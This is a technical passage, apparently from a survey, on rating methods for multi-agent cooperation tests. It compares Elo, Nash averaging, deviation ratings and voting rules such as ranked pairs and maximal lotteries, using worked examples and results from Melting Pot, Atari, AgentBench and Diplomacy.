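| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 (tie) | 0, 5 (partner wins) |
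| Agent defects | 5, 0 (agent wins) | 1, 1 (tie) |

In a same-episode match, a defector can never lose and a cooperator can never win. Suppose three agents play each other for ten rounds per episode. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Grim cooperates until its partner defects, then defects for the rest of the episode. The third agent always defects.

| Agent | Points in its two episodes | Average points | Same-episode matches |
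|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 and 9 | 19.5 | 1 tie, 1 loss |
| Grim | 30 and 9 | 19.5 | 1 tie, 1 loss |
| Always defect | 14 and 14 | 14.0 | 2 wins |

The defector wins both of its episodes 14 to 9, while the two cooperators earn 30 points each when they play each other. Elo ranks the defector first, even though it has the lowest average return.

A rating model that handles ties better would still treat 3-3 and 1-1 as the same result. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025), for example, uses an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that estimates the tendency to tie separately.

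Same-scenario matches avoid the problem. With tit-for-tat as the background player, Grim earns 30 points and the defector 14, so Grim wins. The defector would still win in a scenario with an unconditional cooperator, by 50 points to 30, but that is due to the weakness of focal return discussed earlier, not to Elo. A tester who has only results from a tournament between agents can construct similar matches by comparing how two agents scored in the same role with the same third agent.

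He and colleagues partly recognize the difficulty. They exclude four cooperation and coordination games from their Elo ratings, including Stag Hunt, in which players do best by hunting together, and Public Goods, in which they can contribute to a common pool. For these games they report how often each model outscored another in the same episode, and they note that this does not measure joint success. But the win rates have the same flaw as the ratings. Ties count as matches without a win, so models that hunted the stag together in every round would all get 0%. Two models did score 0.0% in Stag Hunt, and readers cannot tell from that figure alone whether they tied or lost.

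The 18 games the researchers rate with Elo still include Prisoner's Dilemma and Bargaining. In Bargaining, two players negotiate how to divide a set of tokens. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half, while GPT-4o rejected 78% of them, giving up tokens to deny its opponent a larger gain. The researchers treat GPT-5-mini's acceptances as a strategic weakness, which is fair if the aim is to finish ahead. But someone testing for cooperation may want agents to accept deals that leave both sides better off.

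In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues used *deviation ratings* instead of Elo because Elo was designed for zero-sum games. Deviation ratings are a 2025 method for ranking agents in general-sum games.

### Separate ratings in the 2021 Melting Pot study

In 2021, Leibo and colleagues reported Elo ratings alongside average scores, with one set of ratings for the competitive games and another for the rest of the suite. The trained populations never played each other in the scenarios, so the Elo matches were presumably comparisons of their scores. Comparing scores this way would have avoided the problem of relative gain.

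The researchers give no explicit reason for separating the two sets, but there are at least two good ones. First, they trained no prosocial variants for the zero-sum games, because players who share their rewards there always receive zero, so only three of the six methods had results in both groups. Second, the split keeps V-MPO's wins in competitive games from making it look like a better cooperator.

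They then rescaled each set of ratings so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. This keeps the order but removes the main advantage of Elo. Readers can no longer convert a difference in ratings into a chance of winning, because a difference of 1.0 could stand for 20 Elo points or 400.

He and colleagues' results also support separate ratings. The ranking from their six hidden-role games, which supplied 43% of the rated episodes, agreed with the ranking from all 18 games on 42 of the 45 pairs of models. The ranking from Bargaining and the trading game Bohnanza had a correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking. Part of that disagreement is noise, because two games give a less reliable ranking than six. But a tester would learn almost nothing about how well a model negotiates from its overall rating.

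## Nash averaging

Copies distort both methods described so far, because an extra copy of a scenario changes the averages and an extra copy of an agent changes the Elo ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which three agents average 86, 85 and 84 over three tasks. When they add a slight variant of the third task, the averages become 84, 85 and 88, and the order reverses. They proposed *Nash averaging* in 2018 to make such copies harmless. The method still takes a weighted average of each agent's scores, but it calculates the scenario weights from the score table instead of letting the tester choose them.

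### A game between agents and scenarios

The weights come from an imaginary two-player game. The agent player picks a row of the score table, and the scenario player picks a column without knowing the row. The agent player wins the score in the chosen cell, and the scenario player loses the same amount.

| Agent | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 |

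No pair of fixed choices is stable here. If the agent player always picked A, the scenario player would pick scenario 2, where A scores 0.2. The agent player would then switch to B, the scenario player to scenario 1, and the agent player back to A. Both players do better by choosing at random with the right probabilities. An *equilibrium* is a pair of probability distributions, one for each player, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own.

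Let q be the probability of scenario 1. In this table, the scenario player does best when A and B have the same expected score:

0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.4q + 0.6(1 − q)

This gives q = 4/9, and both agents then have an expected score of 0.511. With any other q, one agent would have a higher expected score, and the agent player would pick that agent. By the same reasoning, the agent player picks A with probability 2/9 and B with probability 7/9, which makes both scenarios equally good for the scenario player.

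An agent's *Nash average* is its expected score under the equilibrium scenario weights:

rating of agent i = Σⱼ qⱼ sᵢⱼ

where qⱼ is the weight of scenario j and sᵢⱼ is the agent's score in it. A and B both get 0.511. The agent player's probabilities do not enter the formula, so the two agents tie even though the agent player picks B more often.

When a table has many equilibria, Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its weight. The entropy of the scenario weights is −Σⱼ qⱼ log qⱼ, which is zero if one scenario has all the weight and largest if all scenarios have equal weight. Only one equilibrium has the maximum entropy.

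### Copies and newcomers

The next table shows what happens to the ratings if a tester duplicates scenario 2, or instead adds a third agent, C, which scores 0.5 and 0.55.

| Score table | Means | Weights of scenarios 1 and 2 | Nash averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A 0.55, B 0.50 | 4/9 and 5/9 | A 0.511, B 0.511 |
| Scenario 2 duplicated | A 0.43, B 0.53 | 4/9 and 5/9 (shared by the copies) | A 0.511, B 0.511 |
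| C added | A 0.55, B 0.50, C 0.525 | 7/15 and 8/15 | A 0.527, B 0.507, C 0.527 |

The duplicate reverses the order of the means but does not change the Nash averages, a property called *clone invariance*. Adding C breaks the tie between A and B, although neither agent's scores have changed. Under the old weights C would score 0.528, more than the other two, so the scenario player shifts some weight to scenario 1, where C is weaker, which helps A and hurts B. With fixed weights, adding C could not break the tie, because A's and B's means do not depend on C.

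Copies are harmless because they don't give either player a way to obtain new scores. If one of the two scenario columns is duplicated, any set of weights on the three columns gives every agent the same average as a set of weights on the original two, with the copies' weights added together. The best the scenario player can do is therefore still 0.511, which requires a total weight of 5/9 on scenario 2. If an agent is duplicated, the agent player only gains a second way to obtain the same scores, so the scenario player's best weights are still best and the copy gets the same rating as the original.

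The argument for scenarios has a gap when several sets of weights are equally good. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the equilibria of the two tables correspond to each other, but not that the entropy rule picks corresponding ones. Suppose X scores 0.5 in both scenarios, Y scores 0.4 and 0.1, and Z scores 0.1 and 0.3. X leads with 0.5 under any weights, so every set of weights is optimal and the entropy rule picks equal ones. Y then gets 0.25 and Z gets 0.20. If the tester duplicates scenario 2, equal weights on the three columns give Y 0.20 and Z 0.23, so Z now ranks above Y.

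This can easily happen when testers divide each column by its highest score, because an agent that leads everywhere then scores 1 in every column, just as X scores 0.5 in every column. Nash averaging then reduces to the plain average and is just as sensitive to copies. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in ordinary entropy and replaces ordinary entropy with *affinity entropy*, which counts a group of identical choices as one. If the copies are exact, a tester can delete the duplicates first.

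### The case for including everything

Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that testers no longer need to curate their test sets. Redundant scenarios don't change the result and easy ones get no weight, so including every available scenario and agent does no harm beyond the extra computation. This would be useful for cooperation tests. An average over the Melting Pot suite depends on whether the tester treats seven kitchens as seven games or one, and Nash averaging appears to make that decision unnecessary.

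But two kitchens are not exact copies, because agents get different scores in them. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* tests ranking methods with a more realistic kind of clone, an agent that sits directly above or below the original in every task. For near-copies, Balduzzi and colleagues prove only that a small change in the scores has a small effect on how well each player's strategy does. The weights can still jump, so a difference of 0.01 in the scores of the leader, X, which could easily be noise, can decide the order of Y and Z. If X scored 0.49 in scenario 1 and 0.50 in scenario 2, all the weight would go to scenario 1, and Y would beat Z by 0.4 to 0.1. If X's two scores were swapped, Z would beat Y by 0.3 to 0.1.

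Noise also biases the choice of scenarios. If a suite contains ten versions of one situation, the scenario player will put more weight on those in which the leading agents scored low by chance.

### Nash averages for Clean Up

The seven situations in the Clean Up table from the first section show how the method behaves on real scores. The scaled scores in the next table are again fractions of the highest entry in each column.

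| Training method | Mean of scaled scores | Nash average of raw scores | Nash average of scaled scores | Scaled, without universalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-MPO prosocial | 0.94 | 16.7 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| A3C prosocial | 0.71 | 17.1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| OPRE prosocial | 0.64 | 17.1 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| OPRE | 0.49 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Prosocial V-MPO has the highest score in five of the seven scenarios, but Nash averaging ranks it third on the raw scores and only tied for first on the scaled ones. With the scaled scores, universalization gets 70% of the weight, the scenario with free riders gets 27%, the one with a single reciprocator gets 3%, and the other four get none. The ranking is meant to test how agents treat strangers, but it depends mostly on universalization, the only scenario without strangers.

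If the tester leaves out universalization, 93% of the weight moves to the scenario with altruists, and OPRE's rating rises from 0.01 to 0.81, above that of its prosocial variant. Adding a non-redundant scenario can therefore change the ranking, even though adding a redundant one may be harmless.

### Few scenarios, chosen by the method

The same concentration of weight occurs beyond Clean Up. Unless the scores contain exact coincidences, the number of scenarios with any weight equals the number of agents that the agent player uses, and those agents all tie for first. The 2023 Melting Pot Contest had 23 teams and 51 scenarios, so at least 28 scenarios would normally have had no influence on the ratings.

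Balduzzi and colleagues applied their method to 20 agents on 54 Atari video games. Five games got all the weight, and five agents, including the human baseline, tied at 0.354. They concluded that the algorithms had not yet surpassed humans and that the test set contained too many games that suited the algorithms. However, the average agent scored below 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1 in four of the five games, so the ratings mostly reflect performance in games that few agents play well. The published figures also come from whichever equilibrium the solver returned, which may not be the one with maximum entropy.

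Lanctot and colleagues found the same pattern with eight agents on 54 Atari games. Four games had all the weight, and four agents tied at the top. When they added a random agent and a human baseline, four games again had all the weight and four agents again tied, but only one of the games was the same, and the human replaced one of the algorithms at the top. Part of the change may come from normalization, since a random agent can lower the bottom of the scale.

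Nash averaging was also applied to AgentBench, which tests language models as agents in eight environments. It gave 86.5% of the weight to an online shopping task and the rest to a household task. GPT-4 came first in every environment except shopping, but because shopping had most of the weight, it tied with GPT-3.5-turbo overall. The tie poorly reflects GPT-4's results in the other seven environments.

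A tester who disagrees with the weights has no direct way to change them. With a plain average, a tester can make a scenario count double by entering it twice, but Nash averaging is clone-invariant, so the copy has no effect. Lanctot and colleagues reject invariance to copies of tasks for this reason. The carmaker and the researcher who had good reasons to weight universalization differently could only decide whether to include it. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes control away from the user.

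The method also needs scores on a common scale. Lanctot and colleagues normalized their Atari scores because a skiing game, whose raw scores are large negative numbers, would otherwise take all the weight. Dividing a scenario's scores by a larger number lowers them, which makes the scenario more attractive to the scenario player. The choice of anchors therefore affects the weights here too. *Maximal lotteries*, the voting counterpart of Nash averaging, avoid this problem by using only the order of the agents in each scenario.

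### A scenario in which every agent fails

If scores cannot fall below zero and every agent scores zero in some impossible scenario, the scenario player can do no better than to pick that scenario every time. The scenario then gets all the weight, and every agent is rated zero regardless of its scores in the other scenarios. An easy scenario in which every agent scores 1 does not cause this problem, so the argument for including every scenario holds for easy scenarios but not for impossible ones.

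Balduzzi and colleagues do not guard against this. They subtract the lowest score in each game from all the scores, then divide by the highest result. If all agents have the same score, this divides zero by zero, and they state no rule for that case. Adding a small constant to the divisor, a common programming fix, would produce a column of zeros and cause this failure. Their theorem does not help either, since it shows that in simple cases all the weight goes to the hardest task.

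Such columns could realistically occur in Melting Pot. OPRE scores zero in two of the Clean Up scenarios, so a group of agents like OPRE would produce two such columns. A scenario that is almost impossible is nearly as bad if the tester uses fixed anchors. If the first example had a third scenario in which A scored 0.02 and B scored 0.01, all the weight would move to that scenario and A would rank first. Testers should remove scenarios in which all the agents score the same, and check whether the scores in the most heavily weighted scenarios are too low to be meaningful.

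### Whether worst cases suit cooperation

A cooperation test has no scenario player. The background players in most scenarios pursue their own rewards, and nobody chooses them to make the focal players look bad. According to Liu and colleagues, Balduzzi and colleagues chose an adversary partly for its theoretical benefits. Equilibria of two-player zero-sum games are easy to compute, and it does not matter which one a player uses. These are good mathematical reasons, but they don't show that the resulting weights measure cooperation.

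A better reason is that a developer may not know which partners an agent will meet. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) train agents against the least favourable mixture of scenarios, scored by focal per-capita return. If the training succeeds, the agent does at least as well under any other mixture of the same scenarios. In their experiments, which included a Melting Pot cooking game, this produced more robust agents than self-play or training on an even mixture.

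Nash averaging does not give a buyer the same guarantee. In the first example, only someone who deploys A with probability 2/9 and B with probability 7/9 is guaranteed a score of 0.511. A alone can score as low as 0.2, and B alone as low as 0.4. A buyer who wants one agent and cares most about the worst scenario should prefer B. A ranking by worst scenario would place B first, but the two agents have equal Nash averages.

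Nash averaging also has a problem specific to cooperation. Scores tend to be low when the background players do not help, so the scenario player avoids scenarios where they do. In the Clean Up example with all seven situations, the altruists and turn-takers get no weight because every method scores well when someone else cleans the river. The ratings therefore barely reflect how an agent behaves with willing partners, which is a large part of what a cooperation test should measure.

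Using *regret* instead of the raw score reduces this problem. Regret is the best achievable score in a scenario minus the agent's own. No agent has regret in an impossible scenario, but an agent can have high regret in a scenario with helpful partners if it wastes the opportunity. Villin and colleagues recommend worst-case score where a result below some threshold would be unacceptable, as in surgery, and worst-case regret where the aim is to avoid falling far short of what was possible. *ROTATE* also aims to minimize worst-case regret, but only with competent teammates. In a mixed-motive game, though, an agent may also have regret because it declines to exploit a partner.

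The weights are useful for diagnosis even if a tester does not use them for the ranking. They show which scenarios stop any single agent from winning everywhere, and the episodes from those scenarios are often the most worth watching.

### Games with many players and mixed interests

Nash averaging needs a two-player zero-sum game. When submitted agents play each other, the game may have more than two players, and their interests partly overlap. Such games can have many equilibria that lead to different ratings. Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022) address this by using a broader kind of equilibrium in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*.

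In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a shared random draw assigns a choice to every player. Before the draw, each player can either accept whatever it will be assigned or commit to a fixed choice, and in equilibrium no fixed choice gives a higher average payoff than accepting. An agent's *payoff rating* is the average payoff a player gets when the draw assigns it that agent. In a two-player zero-sum game, the payoff rating under the maximum-entropy equilibrium equals the Nash average.

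The shared draw matters in coordination games. Suppose two people want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Each gets 3 points for meeting at the concert they prefer, 2 for meeting at the other, and 0 if they miss each other. If they choose independently at random, they often miss each other, and the less preferred concert gets a rating of 1.2. With a shared draw they always meet, and the less preferred concert gets a rating of 2.

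Equilibrium ratings tend to give the same value to agents that beat each other in a cycle. Marris and colleagues found a weak cycle in the 2018–19 Premier League results that included Manchester City, Chelsea, Leicester and Crystal Palace. The payoff rating gave all four the same value, although two of them were mid-table clubs. The 2022 method does not guarantee clone invariance, because adding copies of an agent can change how the entropy rule spreads probability.

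*Deviation ratings* restore it. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, start from the same kind of equilibrium but rate an agent by its *deviation gain*, which is how much a player would gain on average by committing to that agent instead of accepting the draw. In equilibrium no gain is positive, so the best possible rating is zero. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Find the distribution over all the players' choices that makes the largest deviation gain as small as possible.
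2. Fix the gains that cannot go any lower as the ratings of those agents.
3. Repeat with the remaining agents until all have a rating.

Each round is a linear program, which solvers handle efficiently. Several distributions may produce the same gains, but the method is invariant because it does not have to choose among them. A copy of an agent only repeats a condition that the distribution already has to meet. In the earlier example, Y and Z are both rated 0.28 below X, with or without the duplicate scenario.

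The ratings always exist and are unique. An agent that does at least as well as another against every combination of opponents never gets a lower rating. Adding an agent whose payoffs are a mixture of those of existing agents leaves the others' ratings unchanged, and so does adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs against a given combination of opponents. Marris and colleagues also show that in two-player zero-sum games the ratings equal Nash averages minus a constant, but Y and Z show that this holds for every agent only if the optimal scenario weights are unique.

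One version of Nash averaging treats a score table as a three-player game. Two players each pick an agent and receive their own agent's score minus the other's. The third picks a scenario and receives the size of that difference. If every agent scores zero in a scenario, the third player receives nothing for picking it, so the method favours scenarios that separate the agents over those in which all of them fail.

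On LiveBench, which tests language models on 18 tasks, this version produced a four-way tie between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, each of which was especially good at a different task. On Atari games, three agents tied for first, and the human baseline rose from 18th place under a plain average to seventh. Liu and colleagues tested invariance directly with a related three-player method, adding up to 500 redundant prompts chosen to hurt Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini stayed first under their ratings, but its Elo rank had dropped sharply by the time they had added 250 prompts.

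Marris and colleagues also used ratings to select agents. They started with eight random strategies for each player, repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones, and measured how far the population was from an equilibrium of the full game. Both plain averages and deviation ratings brought the population closer to equilibrium in a three-player poker game, but only deviation ratings did so in Sheriff, a negotiation game with mixed interests. Neither method improved the average payoff, so this is evidence of greater stability but not of better cooperation.

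*α-Rank* (2019) also covers games with many players and mixed interests, but it uses a model of evolution instead of an equilibrium. As *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) explains, α-Rank orders combinations of strategies by the share of time a random process moving among them spends at each in the long run, and it is not clone invariant.

A stable outcome is not always a cooperative one. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so a deviation rating can never put cooperation ahead. Cooperation can do better in repeated games, but the ratings can still fail to reflect its benefit. For example, suppose the previous section's tit-for-tat and always-defect agents play ten rounds per episode. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each, two defectors earn 10 each, and in a mixed pair the defector earns 14 and tit-for-tat 9. The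 algorithm's first step puts a probability of 1/17 on the tit-for-tat pair and 16/17 on the pair of defectors. Committing to either agent then loses 16/17 of a point on average, so both get a rating of −0.94.

The two agents tie because both pairs are stable, and the method measures what a player loses by deviating, not how much the pair earns. The 2022 payoff rating would separate them, giving tit-for-tat about 30 and the defector 10. Anyone who uses deviation ratings for cooperative agents, as Tewolde and colleagues did, should therefore report average returns as well.

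## Voting rules: each scenario as a voter

Averages and Nash averaging both combine scores from different scenarios, so their results depend on how the tester normalizes the scores. In 2023, Lanctot and colleagues proposed avoiding this by treating an evaluation as an election in which the agents are the candidates and each scenario is a voter. The tester ranks the agents by their scores in each scenario to get that scenario's *ballot*, then combines the ballots with a voting rule. The tester compares scores only within a scenario, so it makes no difference whether an apple is worth one point or ten.

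An election is easiest to decide when it has a *Condorcet winner*, an agent that beats each of the others in more scenarios than it loses to them. In the Clean Up table from the first section, the Condorcet winner is prosocial V-MPO. It beats prosocial A3C in five of the seven situations, prosocial OPRE in six and OPRE in all seven. The majorities among the other three agents contain no cycle, so the full order is prosocial V-MPO, prosocial A3C, prosocial OPRE, OPRE. Nash averaging ranked prosocial V-MPO third on the same raw scores.

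Other elections have no Condorcet winner. Suppose ten scenarios rank four agents as follows.

| Number of scenarios | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C | D |
| 3 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | A | B | D |

A beats B in seven scenarios, B beats C in seven, and C beats A in six. No ranking of the three agrees with all of these majorities, and voting rules handle this conflict differently.

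### Three ways to handle a cycle

*Copeland's rule* gives an agent one point for each rival it beats in a majority of scenarios and half a point for each tie. Here A, B and C tie for first with two points each, and D gets none.

Under *ranked pairs*, the tester sorts the pairwise results by *margin*, the number of scenarios the winner won against its rival minus the number it lost. Starting from the largest margin, the tester accepts each result unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. The three 10–0 wins over D come first, followed by A over B and B over C, each with a margin of 4. C's win over A has a margin of 2 and would complete a cycle, so the tester skips it. The final ranking is A, B, C, D.

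*Maximal lotteries* give each agent a probability instead of a place. Imagine that two players each pick an agent without seeing the other's choice, and the first player wins the margin of its agent over the other's. A maximal lottery is a way of picking at random that never has a negative expected margin, whatever the opponent picks. D is never worth picking, and for the other three the expected margins must all be zero:

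against A: 2p_C − 4p_B = 0

against B: 4p_A − 4p_C = 0

against C: 4p_B − 2p_A = 0

The probabilities are therefore 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C.

Lanctot and colleagues turn this lottery into a ranking by iterating. All agents with a positive probability form the top level. The tester removes them, computes a new lottery for the rest, and repeats until no agents are left. An agent's score is the number of levels below its own plus its probability in its level's lottery. A and C score 1.4, B scores 1.2 and D scores 1.0.

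This ranks B below C, although B beats C in seven out of ten scenarios. In a three-way cycle, an agent's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so B's probability is low only because C beats A narrowly. The levels are informative, but the decimals are a poor basis for ordering agents within a level.

### Clones and groups of scenarios

Lanctot and colleagues compare voting rules by three properties. A rule has *Condorcet consistency* if it ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists. It has *clone consistency* if adding a near-copy of an agent, ranked next to the original on every ballot, does not affect whether any other agent wins. It has *population consistency* if an agent that wins in two separate groups of scenarios also wins in the two groups combined.

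| Rule | Condorcet consistency | Clone consistency | Population consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The *Borda count* gives an agent one point for each rival ranked below it on each ballot. With a complete score table and no ties, an agent's Borda count equals its total number of wins, so the Borda count and Elo produce the same order.

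Adding a copy of C just below C on every ballot shows why Copeland's rule fails the clone test. B and C each beat the copy and rise to three points, while A stays at two and drops out of the tie for first place. Ranked pairs still puts A first, and the maximal lottery does not change.

Clone consistency protects the total probability shared by an agent's clones, but not the agent's rank when a tester turns the lottery into a ranking. Suppose A's team enters three versions of A that beat each other in a cycle like the one above. They split A's probability of 0.4 into 0.16, 0.08 and 0.16, so each now ranks below B.

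Population consistency matters when a suite covers several games. Suppose the ten scenarios above come from one game. In a second game with five scenarios, three rank the agents A-C-B-D and two rank them C-A-B-D. Ranked pairs puts A first in each game. Over all 15 scenarios, C beats both A and B by eight to seven, so C is the Condorcet winner and ranked pairs must put it first, even though A won both games.

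No rule that only names winners can avoid such cases without giving up Condorcet consistency. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) note that with three candidates the conflict already arises among electorates of at most nine voters. They also prove that no rule that only names winners has both population and clone consistency. Maximal lotteries avoid these conflicts because they return probabilities. In the first game they give A and C equal chances instead of electing A outright, so the two games do not have the same outcome. Under mild conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule with population consistency and a stronger form of clone consistency, a result that first appeared in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015).

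### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the difficulty is general. Suppose there are at least three agents and two scenarios, and a rule must turn every possible set of ballots into a consistent ranking. The rule cannot meet all three of these conditions:

- If every scenario ranks A above B, so does the final ranking.
- The final order of A and B depends only on how each scenario orders those two.
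- No single scenario always decides the result.

Few testers would drop the first or third condition, so in practice they give up the second, called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. In the ten-scenario example, ranked pairs puts A above C. If B withdraws, C beats A by six to four and ranks above it, although neither agent's scores have changed. Lanctot and colleagues say maximal lotteries satisfy a probabilistic form of independence, but the iterated ranking does not satisfy it. In that ranking, A and C are tied until B withdraws, which puts C ahead.

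The theorem covers rules that use only the order of the agents, which Zhang and Hardt call ordinal benchmarks. An average of scores with fixed anchors satisfies all three conditions, but it needs a common scale. A tester must therefore either justify a set of anchors or accept that one entrant can change the order of two others.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for both problems in language models' results on 57 academic subjects. Their voters were measures such as accuracy, response time and answer length, not scenarios. They found majority cycles in 51 subjects. When they ranked models by average place, adding one model changed the order of others in 44 subjects. In world history, for example, Claude 3 Opus fell from third to fifth when they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already ranked.

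They also found that majorities are less likely to form a consistent ranking when the voters disagree more. With three measures of accuracy, the majorities always formed one. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, they did so in 81% of cases. A cooperation suite that rewards exploiting some strangers and helping others is probably closer to the mix of accuracy and efficiency measures.

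Gordienko and colleagues suggest a procedure that gives a full ranking only when the data support one. If the majorities form a consistent order, the tester publishes that order. If they don't, but a single agent beats all the others, the tester names it the winner. Otherwise, the tester publishes a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every agent outside it. In the ten-scenario example, the shortlist is A, B and C. On 80 machine-learning data sets, the procedure gave a full ranking for 40, a single winner for another 21 and a shortlist for 18. It is a good default for anyone who does not have to name a winner.

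### Tests on Atari games, language models and Diplomacy

Lanctot and colleagues applied nine voting rules to the results of eight agents on 54 Atari games, the same data that had produced a four-way tie under Nash averaging. No two games ranked the agents in the same order, but Rainbow was the Condorcet winner and came first under every rule. The nine rankings differed only in where they placed A3C. Elo produced the same ranking as the Borda count, as expected.

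Voting was also more stable than Nash averaging. When the researchers added a random agent and a human baseline, voting hardly changed the order of the original eight agents. But the voting rules disagreed about the human, who had the top score in 19 games and did poorly in many others. Counting only first places ranked the human first of ten, while Copeland's rule ranked the human seventh. The choice of rule therefore matters most for agents with uneven scores, such as those of the top two teams in the 2023 Melting Pot Contest.

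The same data show that the exact numbers in a lottery can mean little. A3C and Dueling DQN beat each other in equally many games, so every split of probability between them is a maximal lottery. The published scores were 3.98 for A3C and 3.02 for Dueling DQN. After the researchers added the random agent and the human, Dueling DQN led by 5.83 to 5.17, although the two were still tied head to head. Brandl and Brandt note that an odd number of voters guarantees a unique lottery, so a tester can ensure uniqueness by using an odd number of scenarios and making sure that no two agents tie within any scenario.

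On AgentBench, with 25 language models and eight environments, GPT-4 was the Condorcet winner and came first under every voting rule. Elo also ranked it first, but Nash averaging tied it with GPT-3.5-turbo. These two tests are good evidence against Nash averaging but weak evidence for voting over Elo, because each test had a clear winner that almost any method would find. Contest data can be less clear. In the 2024 Concordia Contest, according to Smith and colleagues, three voting rules agreed on a top contender but ranked the agents below it differently.

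The Diplomacy test compared voting with Elo more directly. The data covered 31,049 games played online by 52,958 people between 2008 and 2019. The researchers ranked the players using 28,049 games, predicted the finishing order in the other 3,000, and repeated this for 50 random splits. Their error measure, the *Kendall tau distance*, counts the pairs of players that a prediction puts in the wrong order. Random guessing would get 10.5 of a game's 21 pairs wrong on average. Copeland's rule had the lowest error and did significantly better than Elo, while the Borda count did significantly worse.

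The advantage over Elo disappeared when *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with a slightly different data split. Elo and Copeland's rule both averaged 8.34 wrong pairs. Ranked pairs and maximal lotteries were too slow to run on so many players, so the test did not include the rule that the 2023 paper recommends. The test's ballots also rank players from the same game by finishing order. In a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma, such ballots would favour defectors, just as same-episode Elo matches do.

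### Soft Condorcet Optimization

The 2024 paper's own method, *Soft Condorcet Optimization* (SCO), approximates an older rule called Kemeny-Young. That rule chooses the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the ballots. Finding it can mean searching through every possible order, and 16 agents have about 21 trillion. SCO instead gives each agent a rating θ and adjusts the ratings to minimize

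Σ N(a, b) × σ((θ_b − θ_a)/τ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of agents, and N(a, b) is the number of ballots that rank a above b. Each of these ballots adds almost nothing if a's rating is far above b's, because σ is then close to 0, and almost 1 if a's rating is far below b's. The total therefore approximates the number of pairwise disagreements between the ballots and the ratings, and the constant τ controls how close the approximation is.

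Lanctot and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner gets the highest possible rating at the true minimum. Their usual search method may miss that minimum, but in elections with up to 500 candidates it ranked the Condorcet winner first in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the number of candidates. Elo has no such guarantee. If two ballots read A-B-C and three read C-A-B, C is the Condorcet winner, but Elo ranks A first because A wins seven pairwise comparisons and C wins six. The researchers call this a failure of Elo, but that is debatable for a cooperation test, since A is never worse than second and C comes last in two of the five scenarios.

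In the Diplomacy test, two versions of SCO reduced the error from 8.34 to 8.10 and 8.05. The gain is small, and the figures are slightly optimistic because they are the lowest points of error curves measured on the test games. SCO's advantage was clearer in simulated tournaments with missing data. When at least 59% of the possible pairings had never occurred, it came closer to the true order than Elo or the other voting rules. This could help a tester who cannot run every agent in every scenario.

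*Active Evaluation of General Agents*, a 2026 study from the same line of work, compared how quickly different methods find the right order as results arrive. On Atari data, the average error for the top three places was 0.019 for SCO, 0.028 for ranked pairs, 0.033 for Elo and 0.242 for a plain average of normalized scores. The researchers had no independent correct order for these agents, so they measured error against the Kemeny-Young ranking, which SCO approximates. On synthetic data with a known order, plain averaging did best or nearly best when the tasks mostly agreed, with an error of 0.003, compared with 0.012 for SCO. The synthetic scores shared a scale, which suits averaging. The two results suggest that averaging is efficient for comparable scores but unreliable otherwise.

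*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) also uses SCO to combine the results of 19 held-out games, with one ballot per game.

### What a ballot leaves out

A ballot records which agents did better but not by how much. Marris and colleagues call this the main disadvantage of voting methods, and the 2023 paper also concedes that the discarded scores may contain useful information.

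In the four-game table from the section on averaging, ordinary A3C came first in three games and last in Clean Up, where it averaged 0.14 and prosocial V-MPO averaged 0.94. If each game casts one ballot, A3C beats every other method by three to one. The ballots would be the same if it had come last in Clean Up by a tiny margin. Its lead of 0.01 over V-MPO in Allelopathic Harvest also counts as a full win, though it could easily be noise. The voting result is more stable than the average because it ignores how badly A3C did in Clean Up. A3C stays ahead until Clean Up has 50% of the weight, compared with 29% under averaging.

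One reply is that large margins are often artifacts of scale. In the King of the Hill scenario with a negative range, normalization turned a win for V-MPO into a score of about −3,200, whereas a ballot would have ranked V-MPO first. This is a strong argument against adding up margins from different games. The argument is weaker when a failure is clear from the raw scores, as when OPRE's players earned no apples among free riders.

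Another reply is that testers can weight the ballots, which Nash averaging does not allow. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, A3C beats its prosocial variant in five of the seven situations. The prosocial variant wins if universalization counts for more than 40% of the vote and the other six share the rest equally. The threshold for the average was almost the same, at 41%. But a weight applies to every comparison in a scenario, so a disastrous loss still counts the same as a narrow one. A tester who cannot accept a disastrous result should set a minimum score for each critical scenario and exclude agents that fall below it before counting votes.

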